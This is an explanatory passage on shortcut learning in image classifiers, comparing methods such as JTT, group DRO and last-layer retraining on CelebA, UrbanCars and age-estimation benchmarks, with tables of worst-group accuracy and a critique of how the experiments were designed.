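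JTT and LfF both give more weight to difficult pictures, on the assumption that these contradict a shortcut. In age estimation, a picture can be difficult because the person looks unusually young or because the recorded date of birth is false, so both methods would also give more weight to false labels.

JTT and LfF also depend on group labels to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6% for JTT and from 77.2% to 24.4% for LfF. Few labels may be enough, since JTT still reached 82.2% with a validation set of 993 pictures. However, such a set would contain only about nine blond men, so the result may be partly luck.

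### Changing the features or the last layer

Engineers can also penalise a network for encoding the cue. The penalty is usually based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. Sarridis and colleagues describe one such method, FLAC, which uses an auxiliary network to capture the unwanted cue.

Like shortcut testing, such a penalty works better for grain than for wrinkles. In the two-cue model, the texture reading correlates at 0.97 with true age, so even a perfect age estimate would contain about 2 bits of information about texture. Removing all of that information would make the estimates unrelated to age. A more suitable penalty would apply only among people of the same age, where a difference in wrinkles should not change the estimate.

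Retraining the last layer takes less computation than changing the features or training a new network. Engineers freeze the rest of the network and fit a new final layer to a balanced set of pictures. One version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), achieved a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% on CelebA in *Peel, Don't Whack*, so the frozen features must have contained enough information about hair colour for that result.

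The choice of pictures used to retrain the last layer matters because the network may have memorised rare examples while learning its features. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) therefore trains the features on one part of the training data and the last layer on another. The method has one setting to tune, the fraction of the data in each part, and it compared favourably with group DRO and JTT.

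A new last layer cannot recover information that the features lack. *Peel, Don't Whack* retrained only this layer on edited bird pictures and reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network, which had been pretrained on ImageNet. Another network, trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four misleading cues, reached only 19.0% with a new last layer, compared with 71.3% when all of it was retrained.

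### How the methods compare on CelebA

The table gives worst-group accuracy on blond hair in three studies, all with the network ResNet-50.

| Method | Group labels | Sagawa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *Peel, Don't Whack* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None for training | 47.8% | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | For training | 83.3% | – | – |
| LfF | For tuning | – | 77.2% | – |
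| JTT | For tuning | – | 81.1% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | For training | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| Last layer retrained (DFR) | For retraining | – | – | 89.9% |

The test set has only 180 blond men, so accuracies near 88% are uncertain by about 5 percentage points, and the table does not show whether DFR or group DRO is better. JTT's result varies far more. *Peel, Don't Whack* used the same optimiser for every method and kept the network from the last epoch, whereas Liu and colleagues tuned the length of training. That may explain why JTT hardly helped in the newer study.

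Helping the worst group made the networks less accurate overall. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, average accuracy fell from 95.6% with ordinary training to 92.9% with group DRO, 88.0% with JTT and 85.1% with LfF. On a test set of about 20,000 pictures, JTT classified about 60 more blond men correctly than ordinary training did, but made roughly 1,500 more mistakes in all. Group DRO classified about 75 more correctly and made about 540 more mistakes.

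In the 2026 work, the researchers also used benchmarks for which they had exact editing tools. On UrbanCars, automatically choosing among these tools and training on the edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for DFR and 80.5% for group DRO. The same procedure reached 72.0% with generated edits. Good edits can therefore work better than group labels, but image editors did not reliably produce them in these experiments.

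### Retraining age classifiers to resist stubble and makeup

Sarridis and colleagues applied five of these training methods to the seven age models they had tested with drawn stubble, moustaches, lipstick and eye makeup. They froze each model's features and trained a small two-layer classifier to label faces as "under 13" or "13 or over". The training pictures came from FairFace and included edited faces equal in number to 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage faces.

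The main measure is the worst-group true-negative rate. This is the percentage of children under 13 whom the classifier correctly judges to be under 13, for the type of edit where that percentage is lowest. The table gives the results, as percentages averaged over three runs, with 1% of the pictures edited.

| Features from | Ordinary training | LfF | Group DRO | FLAC | BPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
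| MiVOLO | 59.2 | 57.8 | 71.0 | 61.4 | 93.0 |
| ViT-Age | 80.6 | 84.0 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 |
| FairFace network | 84.7 | 84.3 | 93.7 | 87.4 | 95.6 |
| MetaCLIP2 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 86.9 | 81.4 | 89.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.8 | 85.2 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 94.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 95.4 |

BPA was the best method for all seven models, and MiVOLO's features gained the most, from 59.2% to 93.0%. Group DRO lowered the rate for ViT-Age and SigLIP2. Ordinary training came closer to BPA when more of the pictures were edited. With 10% edited, it reached 81.4% for MiVOLO and 94.3% for ViT-Age, and BPA was best for only four of the seven models.

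All the test images showed children aged 3 to 9, and the study does not report the retrained classifiers' accuracy on older people. A classifier that labeled everyone "under 13" would score 100% on this test with no flips, but it would be useless for an age check.

The published figures suggest that BPA made the classifier answer "under 13" more often. With ordinary training on MiVOLO's features, adding stubble flipped the classifier's answer for 34.3% of the children it had judged correctly, and it judged 59.2% of all the children correctly with stubble. If stubble almost never corrected a mistake, the classifier must have been right about roughly 90% of the children in the unedited images (59.2/0.657). The same calculation for BPA, with a flip rate of 3.7%, gives about 97%. BPA may have made the classifier better at recognising children, or it may have made "under 13" a more likely answer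 for faces of any age. Testing the classifier on teenagers and adults would distinguish the two.

This gap also makes group DRO's poor results hard to interpret. If its groups included older people, training may have reduced errors on adults by allowing more errors on children, and the test measures only errors on children.

Training and testing also used the same drawing program, and only underage training faces received the drawings. In the training set, a computer-drawn beard was therefore perfect evidence that a person was under 13. A classifier could have learned a new shortcut, treating drawn stubble as a sign of a child, and scored very well on this test. That classifier might fail on a child with marker-pen stubble, or misjudge an adult whose makeup resembled the drawn version. A better experiment would add the drawings to both age classes in training and use real makeup, or at least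 a different program, for the test.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Pictures usually contain several misleading cues, and removing one may make a network rely more on the others. Li and colleagues measured this effect on the UrbanCars dataset. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the co-occurring object or both contradict the type of car.

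| Training method | Background contradicts | Object contradicts | Both contradict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| JTT, first network trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

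Training with labels for only one cue more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the other. JTT had the same problem because the network learned the two cues at different times. After one epoch, a single pass through the training pictures, the network relied mainly on the background, so it made mistakes on pictures with unusual backgrounds. After two epochs, it relied more on the object.

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the effect with a simple model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer. Suppose a network sorts faces into under 40 and over 40. The face itself contributes 2 units of evidence, makeup 2.5 and image quality 1.5. For a person whose makeup is misleading but whose image quality agrees with their age, the total is 2 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the answer is right. If training removes the influence of image quality, the total falls to −0.5 and the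 answer becomes wrong. For a person whose makeup and image quality both mislead, the same change raises the total from −2 to −0.5, but the answer is still wrong.

In this model, covering more cues can lower accuracy for some groups but never for the worst group. The same pattern appeared in the bird pictures with watermarks, where training on replaced backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% for birds with only a misleading watermark but greatly improved it for the worst group.

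Li and colleagues also report that training on pictures with altered textures strengthened another shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and networks learned to associate it with cartons. Adding the watermark to test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points for an ordinary network and by 36 for one trained on altered textures. The six-point difference is weak evidence, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so it amounts to three pictures. The UrbanCars results are more convincing. An age estimator trained to rely less on wrinkles could likewise rely more on hair colour, glasses or makeup, so engineers should repeat the tests for those cues after any repair.

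### Discarding a cue or discounting it

Suppressing a cue also discards any real evidence it contains. In the cat and dog experiment, a model trained the ordinary way was 99.2% accurate on pictures with the usual cues and 0% accurate on the worst group. Training on edits to all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to about 71%, but only about 73% was achievable from the animals alone, so most of the original accuracy had come from the cues. Those cues were artificial marks such as coloured borders, so ignoring them would do no harm in real use, whereas an age estimator that ignored wrinkles would become less accurate.

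Another approach keeps the cue but reduces its influence when it is unreliable. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble does this for known kinds of change. Several last layers share one set of features, and each is trained on pictures altered in a different way, such as with new textures or new backgrounds. Another classifier estimates which change a picture has undergone, and its probabilities determine how much each last layer counts.

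Suppose a last layer trained on clean faces gives an age of 32.8 years for the 24-year-old woman in the grainy portrait, and one trained on grainy faces gives 25.0. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability that the picture is grainy, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 25.0 + 0.1 × 32.8 = 25.8 years.

On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced the three drops in accuracy to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and accuracy on the usual pictures fell only from 97.6% to 96.7%. On ImageNet, adding a watermark lowered accuracy by 6.2 points with the complete method, which recognises the change, but by 17.8 points when the last layers all counted equally.

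The two-cue model shows how these strategies differ. The table gives root-mean-square errors in years, assuming that grain raises the texture reading by 10 years and that the estimator always detects the grain.

| Strategy | Clean photographs | Grainy photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train on clean photographs only | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Never use texture | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Train on half clean, half grainy photographs, with fixed weights | 4.7 | 4.7 |
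| Ignore texture when there is grain | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Subtract 10 years from the texture reading when there is grain | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Ignoring texture only in grainy pictures is never worse than ignoring it in every picture. Correcting the reading is better still, but real grain would not add the same number of years to every face. Training on both grainy and clean photographs is a reasonable compromise when the estimator cannot detect grain reliably. If it missed grain in a fifth of the grainy pictures and wrongly detected it in a fifth of the clean ones, the fourth strategy's errors would rise to 4.4 and 7.3 years.

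Grain should be fairly easy to recognise because it also covers the background, where it can't be confused with skin. A filter that smooths only the face is harder to detect, and a careful user of an age check could choose one that leaves few traces. When the estimator detects a filter or drawn stubble, the age check can require another photograph or a different proof of age instead of relying on a corrected estimate.
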